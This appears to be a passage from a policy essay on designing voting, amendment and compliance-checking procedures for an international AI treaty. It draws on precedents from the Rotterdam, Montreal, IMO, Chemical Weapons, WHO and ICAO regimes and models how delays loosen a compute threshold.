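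The treaty requires consensus to add a chemical but allows a three-quarters vote to amend its main text, and the proposal's supporters sought such a vote. China objected that they were changing the existing list, which required consensus. Russia twice appealed the president's decision to hold a vote and lost both appeals by secret ballot. In the final ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting supported the proposal, which needed 99, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023).

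India said afterwards that the 40 opponents represented more than half of the world's population. The ballot was secret, so nobody could check this, but it is a serious objection to counting each state equally. A three-quarters majority of states can contain a minority of the people a rule affects or, for AI, almost none of the companies.

Consensus has produced some results under the Rotterdam Convention. In 2025 the conference listed the pesticide carbosulfan, which it had failed to list at four earlier meetings, and a formulation of fenthion that had been on its agenda for ten years. It postponed eight other proposals to 2027. Kazakhstan had suggested removing any item left unresolved after three ordinary meetings, but withdrew the idea. Under that rule, carbosulfan would have been removed from the agenda before governments agreed to list it.

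Voting has practical problems too. On the last day of the 2025 meetings, the parties to the related Basel Convention on hazardous waste needed to vote on a disputed election. Russia asked for a quorum check, and the vote could not take place because too few delegations were still there.

### Climate and plastics: the missing rule

The UN climate convention requires its conference to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. At the first session, in Berlin in 1995, governments could not agree on the draft voting rule, partly because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority decisions. The conference has since applied the other draft rules and taken its substantive decisions by consensus. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort, but the parties did not adopt the amendment.

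The lack of a voting rule gives the chair considerable power. At Cancún in 2010, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared a package of decisions adopted over Bolivia's open objection. She argued that consensus did not give one country a veto. At Baku in 2024, the Azerbaijani presidency declared a new climate finance goal adopted before India could speak, and India's delegate then rejected the decision from the floor. A chair who does this can rescue a negotiation, but a government that objected will have an excuse to ignore the result. The result would also be weaker evidence of what the parties agreed, as the International Court of Justice's approach to conference decisions implies.

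Negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution have been trying to avoid the same problem. They began in 2022 and planned to finish within two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). In Paris in 2023, they argued for much of a week about whether the negotiating committee could vote. Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among those opposed, and the committee settled for a note recording the disagreement.

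Governments also disagree about whether the future conference of the parties should be able to vote. Those that want a strong treaty would let it vote when consensus fails, so that it could add products and chemicals later. Oil producers and some others want to require consensus, because a vote could eventually impose limits they had kept out of the original text.

The plastics treaty talks collapsed in August 2025 after opposition from oil-producing countries, and a new text published a year later was less ambitious, according to *Plastic pollution*, an AFP report in Premium Beauty News. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported that governments were still divided over production limits in December 2026 and will meet again in Nairobi in March. They have not settled whether the conference may vote. The weaker the first version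 of the treaty, the more the voting rule will matter, because supporters will be relying on the conference to strengthen it. The same would be true of an AI treaty that began with little more than a reporting format.

Both cases suggest that the voting rule should be in the treaty itself. A government that wants a veto can block adoption of the conference's rules of procedure indefinitely while remaining a full member. If the rule is in the treaty, that government has to accept it or stay out.

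### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human control since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but they don't bind anyone. Its votes do show how many countries support controls. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

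The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. A group of seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days a year and a draft by 2028. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

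Early on 21 November the conference agreed to start developing rules. It gave the experts two years but did not decide whether the result would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the parties had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed this to American and Russian opposition. The experts must work by consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarised the Guardian's account. Russia or the United States can therefore block the text again in 2028.

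Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did over landmines. After the same convention produced only weak restrictions in 1996, Canada led talks outside it, and governments adopted a complete ban in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia.

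### Everyone votes, or two powers decide

Governments that want nearly every country to join and vote argue first that this would make the standards more legitimate. A failure of a frontier model, or an attack that uses one, could harm people in countries with no AI industry. Those countries would also have to enforce the rules, by inspecting data centres and controlling exports of chips and chip-making machines. Their parliaments will find it easier to fund this work if their delegates helped to set the standard.

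The practical argument is that if two countries restrict training and a third doesn't, developers have a reason to move to the third. Scher and colleagues, who favour a small council, accept that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under an American and Chinese agreement without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A state that has a vote also has a way to change a rule it dislikes without leaving the treaty.

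The argument for a small council is that no majority can make the United States or China stop training a model. If 100 countries outvoted them, they could leave, and the treaty would cover little of the activity it was written to control. The landmine ban has many members and clear rules, but three of the largest military powers are outside it. If the two governments had vetoes, neither could impose a threshold on the other, so they would risk less by joining. They could also act quickly, because neither would have to persuade dozens of delegations whose countries will never host a large training run.

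Scher and colleagues, who support the council, expect the influence of the two powers to bring in nearly all other states as members, helped by security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

This is plausible for small states that depend on either power, but less so for India, France or the Gulf states, which have money and AI ambitions of their own. They might sign and then enforce the rules loosely. When the two powers disagree, their council can be as deadlocked as a conference of 128 parties.

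The universal side is right about which states have to cooperate, and the council side is right about which states could make a threshold worthless by leaving. A compromise would use different voting rules for different standards. A two-thirds vote could settle the incident-report format, because no leading power is likely to leave over it. For the compute threshold, requiring both a majority of all parties and a majority of the host states would protect the hosts as a group. But the other hosts could still outvote the United States, so the American government might insist on its own veto. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its parties have never amended, gives some states such a veto. Any amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic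 Energy Agency.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The American government currently rejects both designs. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, criticized many international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and called for countering Chinese influence in them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He rejected global governance again at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and President Trump told the General Assembly much the same in September.

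The position leaves some room for narrower agreements, since Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in his 2025 speech to the General Assembly. But a council that could forbid an American company's training run would be hard to reconcile with what his officials have said, even if the United States had a veto.

China's official position is much closer to the universal side. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 gives the UN a central role and supports the existing international standards bodies. On the day China published it, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. In a 2023 initiative, China opposed "exclusive groups" in AI. The phrase was aimed at American alliances, but joining a two-member council would be hard to reconcile with it.

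A government can support the UN and still oppose majority votes. At the Rotterdam conference in 2023, China's delegate said that parties should not vote on substantive matters, because subjecting a minority to the majority harms everyone. If China took the same view of AI, it would want a body that every country could join but in which a majority could not outvote it. In February 2026 both governments joined more than eighty others in endorsing the New Delhi summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary measures and created no voting body.

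## Bringing a new or amended standard into force in time

Governments usually don't have to follow a standard as soon as a conference adopts it. The treaty first gives them time to ratify the change, object to it or opt out, which takes from six months to several years. Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so a compute threshold can become much less effective before it applies to anyone. Treaties have shortened the wait in several ways. The best-known method is that of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, where the United States and oil-producing states have resisted its use for more than a year.

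### From ratification to silence

Ratification is the slowest route. Governments had been proposing since 2009 to amend the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that don't damage the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. The parties agreed to the amendment in Kigali in October 2016, and it entered into force a little over two years later, on 1 January 2019, after reaching the required 20 ratifications. It bound only the states that had ratified it, so China had no obligation to cut HFCs until 2021, and the United States had none until January 2023, although Congress had already passed its own law to reduce them. To persuade other states to join, the amendment bars its parties from trading HFCs with non-parties from 2033.

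For chemicals they already control, the same parties can adjust the limits without ratification under Article 2(9) of the Protocol. A proposal has to reach all the parties at least six months before the meeting. If they can't reach consensus, they vote by double majority, and the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the UN, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties.

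In September 2007 the parties used this power to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, an older family of refrigerants, by ten years. The new schedule took effect the following May. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would respond to being outvoted. The power covers only substances the treaty already controls, which is why HFCs needed an amendment. In an AI treaty, a similar clause could lower a compute threshold but could not add a new limit on chips.

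The IMO began treating silence as acceptance because its earlier method had failed. Six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the treaty on safety at sea, never entered into force because too few governments got round to accepting them. Under MARPOL, the 1973 treaty on pollution from ships, a change to an annex counts as accepted unless a third of the parties, or parties whose ships make up half the world's tonnage, object within a set period of at least ten months. The change enters into force six months after it is accepted. The minimum is therefore 16 months, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by the shipowners' association BIMCO. If too few states object to block the change, those that did object are not bound by it, but their ships still have to satisfy inspectors in the ports of states that apply it.

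The 1974 version of SOLAS has a similar procedure that takes at least 18 months. After the attacks of September 2001, governments wrote a security code for ships and ports, adopted it in December 2002 and used this procedure to bring it into force by July 2004.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation on a technical change to an annex. If it recommends the change, the parties have another 90 days to object, and an approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval. The process can therefore take about a year, and the approved change binds every party. But if even one party objects, the proposal goes to the next conference.

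That is what happened with the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed in secret. After someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of the agents to the convention's list. The council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which denied any role in the attack, had proposed its own list, but the council did not support it. Russia then objected to the Western proposal within the 90 days. It later dropped the disputed part of its list, and in November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

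The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. The main text already banned the agents as weapons, but the delay postponed the duty to declare them. With a compute threshold, no such ban would apply during a delay unless the AI treaty's main text included one.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which oblige 196 states to report dangerous outbreaks, use an opt-out. An amendment binds every state that doesn't reject it in time, however many others do. On 1 June 2024 the members adopted a package of amendments that included a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". They had ten months from the formal notification in September 2024 to reject it. The United States rejected it on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, arguing that the terms were vague and could give the organization influence over American health policy. The amendments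 took effect for most other countries in September 2025.

| Route | Change | Adopted | In force | States it does not bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Kigali Amendment on HFCs | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | All that have not ratified |
| Binding adjustment | Earlier phase-out of HCFCs | September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | None that had accepted controls on HCFCs |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | Security code for ships and ports | 12 December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | Any party that objected |
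| Tacit acceptance (MARPOL) | Emission limits in the north-east Atlantic | April–May 2026 | 1 September 2027 (planned) | Any party that objects in time |
| No objection, then conference | Listing of Novichok agents | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | None |
| Opt-out | International Health Regulations | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2025 | The United States, Italy and several others |

### The vote on the shipping framework

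In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a Net-Zero Framework to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from ships, which produce about 3 per cent of the world's total. The framework would amend MARPOL's annex on air pollution. It set two limits on a ship's emissions per unit of energy used, both of which would tighten between 2028 and 2035. Owners of ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund that helped developing countries with cleaner shipping.

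After approval, governments still had to vote on adoption at an extraordinary session in October. The timetable left no room for delay, because the text required monitoring to start on 1 January 2028. Support was also weaker than the April result suggested. BIMCO notes that many states abstained and the United States did not attend.

The American government then campaigned against the framework, which it called a global carbon tax. On 10 October 2025 the secretaries of state, energy and transportation said they were considering visa restrictions and other measures against countries that supported the framework, according to *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Mcarthur, 2025). *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change* (Wittels, 2025) reported that the government also threatened tariffs and port levies.

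On the second day of the session, the United States proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, arguing that tacit acceptance stifled debate on an unprecedented proposal. Under explicit acceptance, two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world tonnage, would have had to write to the IMO to accept the amendment. According to the IMO website, quoted in Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, most amendments that required explicit acceptance never entered into force.

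Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep the usual procedure. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China had backed the framework a day earlier but seemed to favour explicit acceptance. Supporters complained that nobody had raised the point before and that the text relied on fixed dates. BIMCO feared that under explicit acceptance some requirements might apply retroactively if enough governments accepted the amendment only after those dates.

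The drafting group sent back a text containing both options, according to the company that runs Liberia's ship registry (LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025)). The committee never chose between them. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. BIMCO found some comfort in the adjournment because the committee had decided nothing and so had set no precedent against tacit acceptance.

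The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including one that created the north-east Atlantic emission area. The committee adopted that measure by the normal procedure when it met again in the spring of 2026, and it is due to enter into force in September 2027, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). So tacit acceptance still worked for a measure that few governments opposed, though about half a year late.

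### What happened in 2026

Nearly a hundred delegations spoke about the framework at the spring session without finding a compromise. In its submission, the United States again called for explicit acceptance and said that assuming a state's support was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", according to Shipping Telegraph. Argentina, Liberia and Panama opposed the fund and wanted a system that raised no revenue, according to S&P Global. Schuler (2026) nevertheless reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was largely intact after a round of talks in September.

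By November the framework's prospects were worse. Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, told an industry convention that it "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced". She wanted voluntary compliance, a single target and no IMO fund (Ship & Bunker, *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"*, 2026). Later that month a working group met in London. Most of the states that spoke still supported the original design, but the group could not agree on a text. Some members objected even to formally recognising a summary that Japan and Singapore had prepared (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026). Several delegations now argued that mandatory payments fell outside MARPOL's air pollution annex.

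The committee had kept 4 December free to resume the adjourned session and vote. On 30 November it extended its ordinary meeting to cover that day instead (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). DiBella said she had warned the countries with large ship registries of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan (MarineLink, *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2026).

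The meeting ended with a three-page outline and no legal text. The outline replaces the two limits with a single one that would later split into two, and it leaves the numbers undecided. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) also describes a new option that would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga warned that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

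The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue would make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the certification that the rules depend on (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His argument is reasonable, because a rule adopted over the objections of the countries that register and inspect ships might not be enforced in practice. But not voting also gives those who threaten the most considerable influence over the timetable.

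Under the new plan, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would start complying in 2030. Governments will negotiate again in April 2027 and could resume the adjourned session on 15 October 2027, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. If they adopted a text that day, the 16-month minimum would run until February 2029, so another postponement could easily delay entry into force by another year.

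### Fast procedures and powerful objectors

Tacit acceptance speeds up entry into force after adoption, so the framework's opponents concentrated on preventing adoption. They needed only a majority at one meeting to vote to adjourn, whereas defeating the amendment after adoption would have required formal objections from a third of the parties or from parties with half of world tonnage. An AI treaty could make blocking a standard this way harder by limiting adjournments to a few weeks, or by requiring the same majority to postpone a vote as to adopt a standard.

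It is difficult to judge how far the American threats changed the result. Some governments had doubts about the cost, the supply of clean fuel, and the use of a pollution treaty to raise money, though the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use it that way. A different procedure would not have removed those doubts. If the committee had adopted the framework by a narrow vote, its opponents might still have blocked it during the objection period. Liberia and Panama together register roughly a third of the world's tonnage, so adding a few more large registries would have been enough to reach half.

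The Novichok change is a more encouraging comparison. Russia could delay the listing but accepted it once the package included agents from its own proposal. Accepting was also easier because no state openly defended possessing these weapons. A government would find it much harder to accept a threshold that stops one of its companies from training its next model, and there may be nothing of similar value to add to the package.

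Under the health regulations, a country that objects to an amendment can opt out and let the others proceed. The amendments took effect on time for most countries, but not for the United States. The same outcome would be tolerable for an AI incident-report format, because the remaining countries could still warn one another about failures, including those of American models used on their territory. But a compute threshold would be close to useless if the United States opted out, because much of the training it was supposed to cover would take place there.

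### How delay weakens a compute threshold

If better training methods multiply what a fixed amount of compute can achieve by *g* each year, a delay of *T* years loosens a threshold by a factor of

L = gᵀ

With g = 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3⁰·⁵, or about 1.7, in half a year and by a factor of about 16 in two and a half years. Suppose the conference adopts a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that enters into force two and a half years later. A developer who stays just below it could then train a model as capable as one that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the day of the vote.

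The value of *g* is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8 a year. Its range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which puts *g* between about 1.8 and 5.3, and its later work suggested somewhat faster progress. These estimates describe past gains, and AI systems that help to improve training methods could raise the rate.

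| Time from adoption to entry into force | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok listing, about 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| HCFC adjustment, about 8 months | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| MARPOL minimum, 16 months | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Kigali Amendment, about 26 months | 4.6 | 11 | 35 |

The faster the technology moves, the more the choice of procedure matters. At g = 2, ratification on Kigali's timetable leaves a threshold about three times looser than an adjustment would. At g = 5, the difference is more than twelvefold. These figures leave out the time before adoption. If a threshold had followed the shipping framework's timetable, with the vote postponed from October 2025 to October 2027 and entry into force 16 months later, then at g = 3 it would be almost 40 times looser by the time it applied than in October 2025.

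A predictable delay does less harm than an unpredictable one, because the conference can allow for it. For a threshold to be as strict in 16 months as 10²⁶ FLOP is today, the conference could set it at 10²⁶ ÷ 4.3, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would probably complain that the lower figure goes beyond the current evidence, and they might be right if progress slowed. The conference can't make this adjustment when a change needs ratification, because nobody knows when the last necessary government will ratify.

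Announcing the date a standard takes effect also gives companies a reason to finish their largest training runs before then. The conference could apply the standard to every model released after that date, including models trained earlier. That works for a rule that requires testing or notification, but it comes too late for one that prohibits the training itself.

Other standards lose value differently. A capability test can work well for a year and then fail within weeks, so a smooth formula can't describe its decline. Delaying a new incident-report format by a year does little harm, provided governments keep using the old one.

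### The arithmetic of silence

Unanimity makes the delay longer and less predictable. If each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention were 95 per cent likely to accept an amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be about 34 per cent with 21 parties and below 5 per cent with 60. For a 90 per cent chance that all 21 would accept, each would have to be 99.5 per cent likely to do so.

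Requiring two-thirds instead of unanimity helps, but less than one might expect if governments are slow. Suppose none of the 21 opposes a new standard, but each has only a 60 per cent chance of completing its domestic approval within two years. The chance that at least 14 of them finish in time is

Σ (k = 14 to 21) C(21, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent. Under tacit acceptance the slow governments would count as accepting. If each of the 21 had a 5 per cent chance of actively objecting, the chance of getting the seven objections needed to block the standard would be about 1 in 20,000.

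The Chemical Weapons Convention's no-objection rule falls in between. Governments don't have to do anything to accept a change, but any one of the 193 parties can stop the quick procedure by objecting. If each party had an independent one-in-200 chance of objecting, a proposal would get through without objection only 38 per cent of the time. The rule works as well as it does because the conference can still decide on the change after a party objects.

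All of these calculations assume that governments decide independently, and the shipping dispute gives good reason to doubt this. When a major power threatens dozens of countries with the same tariffs, the share of governments that object can jump from almost none to more than a third.

### Ways to shorten the wait

A treaty can set dates on which the conference has to review a standard. The Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, and the IMO is considering periodic reviews of its emission limits in light of the fuels and technology available. For AI, the interval would have to be much shorter, perhaps a year. A review date can't make the parties agree, so the treaty should also specify what happens if they don't. Those who want a looser rule have a strong reason to stall if the old threshold continues, and a stronger one if it expires. A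 default that tightens the threshold would give them a reason to negotiate.

A formula can supply that default. The conference could adopt

F(t) = F₀ ÷ gᵗ

where F₀ is the starting threshold and *t* the number of years since it took effect. With F₀ = 10²⁶ and g = 3, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, with no further votes. Governments would consent to the whole schedule once, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to reductions years in advance. National legislatures could also see exactly what they were approving, which may ease the constitutional worry about letting a foreign meeting change American law.

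The main weakness of a formula is that someone has to choose *g*. If the treaty fixes it at 3 and the true rate is 2, the threshold will be 3.4 times too strict after three years. If the true rate is 5, it will be 4.6 times too loose. The treaty could have its technical body recalculate the rate every year, within limits, but governments would then argue about the body's data and membership. A different formula could set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep the number of affected developers manageable, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, and models with dangerous capabilities might fall below it.

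Provisional application lets states follow a treaty or amendment before it formally binds them. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty says so or the states otherwise agree. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally when it joined in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and inspectors arrived about two weeks before the treaty entered into force for Syria. Under an AI treaty, willing governments could start using a new capability test the day after the vote while the others completed their procedures.

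Governments have become more cautious about provisional application since the Yukos case. Russia had signed the 1994 Energy Charter Treaty and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators held that the treaty still bound Russia and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. An AI treaty could reduce this concern by stating which articles apply provisionally and letting a state end provisional application at short notice.

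Emergency powers are the fastest remedy. The head of the World Health Organization can issue temporary recommendations during a health emergency, but these are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed. Scher and colleagues propose letting a Director-General impose a binding threshold for thirty days. None of the ordinary procedures is that quick. If an emergency threshold expired after a month and the permanent one took eight months to enter into force, developers would have seven months to train models that the emergency rule had forbidden. The emergency threshold should last until the conference votes and, if the conference adopts it, until the permanent rule applies. To prevent abuse, the treaty could let a majority of the parties cancel the emergency threshold at any time.

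### Does silence count as consent?

The American objection at the IMO was self-interested, and its timing suggests that delay was part of the purpose, but it could still be partly correct. A government that joined MARPOL's annex on air pollution agreed to be bound by new limits on sulphur in fuel unless it objected. It is much less clear whether it also agreed to be bound in this way to a system that would collect billions of dollars. Speed and consent conflict mostly when a conference uses a procedure meant for routine changes to make a large one.

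A state may also stay silent because nobody there was paying attention. A small foreign ministry with two officials for all technical treaties may miss a ten-month deadline, and its parliament may learn of a new obligation only when it takes effect. In 2022 the World Health Organization's members shortened the time for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, the Dutch because their parliament needed more time. Those four countries therefore kept the 18-month period.

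Defenders of tacit acceptance reply that states consented to the procedure when they ratified the treaty, and that they can object, opt out or leave. They can also cite the World Shipping Council, which represents container lines and warned that explicit acceptance could bring uncertainty lasting years or decades. In AI, a threshold that nobody updated during that time would become looser every year without any government's consent, so the delay would not preserve the terms that governments originally accepted.

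The reply is convincing for changes that keep a standard about as strict as it was, but weak for changes that add a new kind of duty. An AI treaty could use tacit acceptance for changes that keep the standard about as strict and require ratification for new kinds of duty. It could also make a party's silence somewhat better evidence of agreement by copying a provision of Article XV, which requires each party to acknowledge receipt of the council's recommendation within ten days. If a government didn't acknowledge receipt, the secretariat could telephone it while there was still time to object.

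## Checking whether states and developers comply

Once a standard is in force, the parties have to find out whether governments and developers are following it. Sometimes the evidence comes from outside the treaty. By 2010 every party to the Montreal Protocol had reported ending production of CFC-11, a gas for making insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists showed that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements traced around half of the increase to eastern China. AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so the parties to an AI treaty would depend more on what states report and what outsiders can check.

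### From national reports to surprise visits

The cheapest method is to have each party report on its own compliance. Reports reveal honest mistakes and differences of interpretation, but a cheating government can leave things out, as the Soviet Union did while it secretly developed biological weapons.

Peer review lets governments question one another's reports. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, parties exchange reports on their nuclear power stations every three years, send one another written questions and meet to discuss the answers. Reviewers have to know enough to ask probing questions, and few governments could yet do that for frontier AI.

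In an audit, outside specialists examine a government's laws, staff and records and ask for proof. Routine inspectors also check the weapons, chemicals or machines themselves. Under START I, according to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry an item the treaty limited. New START relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges, possibly because permanent monitoring was expensive and the two governments trusted each other more.

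Routine inspectors mostly see what a state has declared. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors found the violations afterwards. Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap by letting one party demand a visit to a suspicious site at short notice, whether or not the host has declared it.

Every kind of inspection needs the host's cooperation. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but neither could properly confirm that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

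### How aviation sets standards and records exceptions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has the most developed audit system for technical standards. Its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, puts the technical standards in annexes. An assembly of all the members normally meets every three years, but a council of 36 elected states adopts the standards.

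1. Expert panels and a technical commission draft the standard, and ICAO asks all its members for comments.
2. The council adopts it by a two-thirds vote, which takes 24 states.
3. The members have at least three months to register disapproval. The standard takes effect unless a majority of them, 97 states, do so.
4. A state whose own rules differ from the standard has to notify ICAO. For an amendment, it has 60 days from adoption.

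Twenty-four governments can therefore set a standard for all 193. The others tolerate this partly because any of them can file a "difference" and keep its own rule. The exception is over the high seas, where every state must follow ICAO's rules of the air. A state that files a difference is not in breach, since filing is meant to tell pilots and other governments what to expect.

Many states are bad at identifying and reporting differences between their own rules and ICAO's standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO. About 80 per cent had trouble identifying significant differences and publishing them in the official guides that pilots use. A state that has filed no differences may comply fully, or its officials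 may never have compared its rules with the annex. An AI treaty that copied this procedure should require each party to report whether it complies with each standard.

### What the audits found

ICAO launched its audit programme in 1999, after fatal accidents had become more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s. For the audits of 2022 to 2024, its auditors had a list of 790 questions. These covered eight areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation, and eight elements of oversight, from passing an aviation law to resolving the safety problems that inspectors find. Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the state's score is

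effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If a state can't show enough evidence, the auditors record a finding, and the state's score rises only after it fixes the problem and ICAO verifies the fix. Anyone can compare states in the online viewer on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page.

The world average rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent at the end of 2024. In July 2026 ICAO put it at 69 per cent for 2025. The average for Europe and the North Atlantic, a region that also includes North Africa and Central Asia, was 78.0 per cent in 2025 (ICAO, 2026). Asia and the Pacific averaged 66.6 per cent in January 2026 (FBC News, *Fiji tops global aviation safety*, 2026), and eastern and southern Africa averaged 61.2 per cent in February 2026 (Observer24, *NCAA surpasses global aviation safety benchmark*).

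The scores for separate elements of oversight, as they stood at the end of 2024, are more informative.

| Region | Aviation law (%) | Surveillance (%) | Resolving safety problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| South America | 78.3 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 74.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
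| Eastern and southern Africa | 73.5 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Western and central Africa | 82.6 | 48.5 | 35.7 |
| World | 78.3 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Governments everywhere do better at passing laws than at acting on what their inspectors find, and in western and central Africa the gap is 47 points. Understaffing is a large part of the reason. ICAO found that 45 per cent of states did not ensure that their aviation authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because industry pays more. If the conference of the parties to an AI treaty measured compliance only by counting countries with an AI safety law, it would greatly overestimate it.

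An audit can push a government to improve. Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.2 to 91.5 per cent after ICAO checked its corrections in April 2026, according to African Pilot (2026). Its score for aerodromes, where auditors had found 53 unsatisfactory answers in 2023, rose from 57.5 to a preliminary 95.2 per cent. But progress doesn't always last. Among audits that ICAO could compare with an earlier one, scores rose in 50, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. In 2025 the auditors recorded 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026).

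### What the scores miss

Some of the scores are very old. In April 2026 South Korea's score for overseeing aerodromes was 98 per cent, based on an audit from May 2008 (ICAO, 2026). In December 2024 a Jeju Air jet overran the runway at Muan and hit a concrete-reinforced embankment, killing 179 people. Nobody can blame the score for the crash, but a 2008 audit could not show how well officials were checking airports in 2024. ICAO scheduled a new audit of South Korea for 2 to 15 December 2026.

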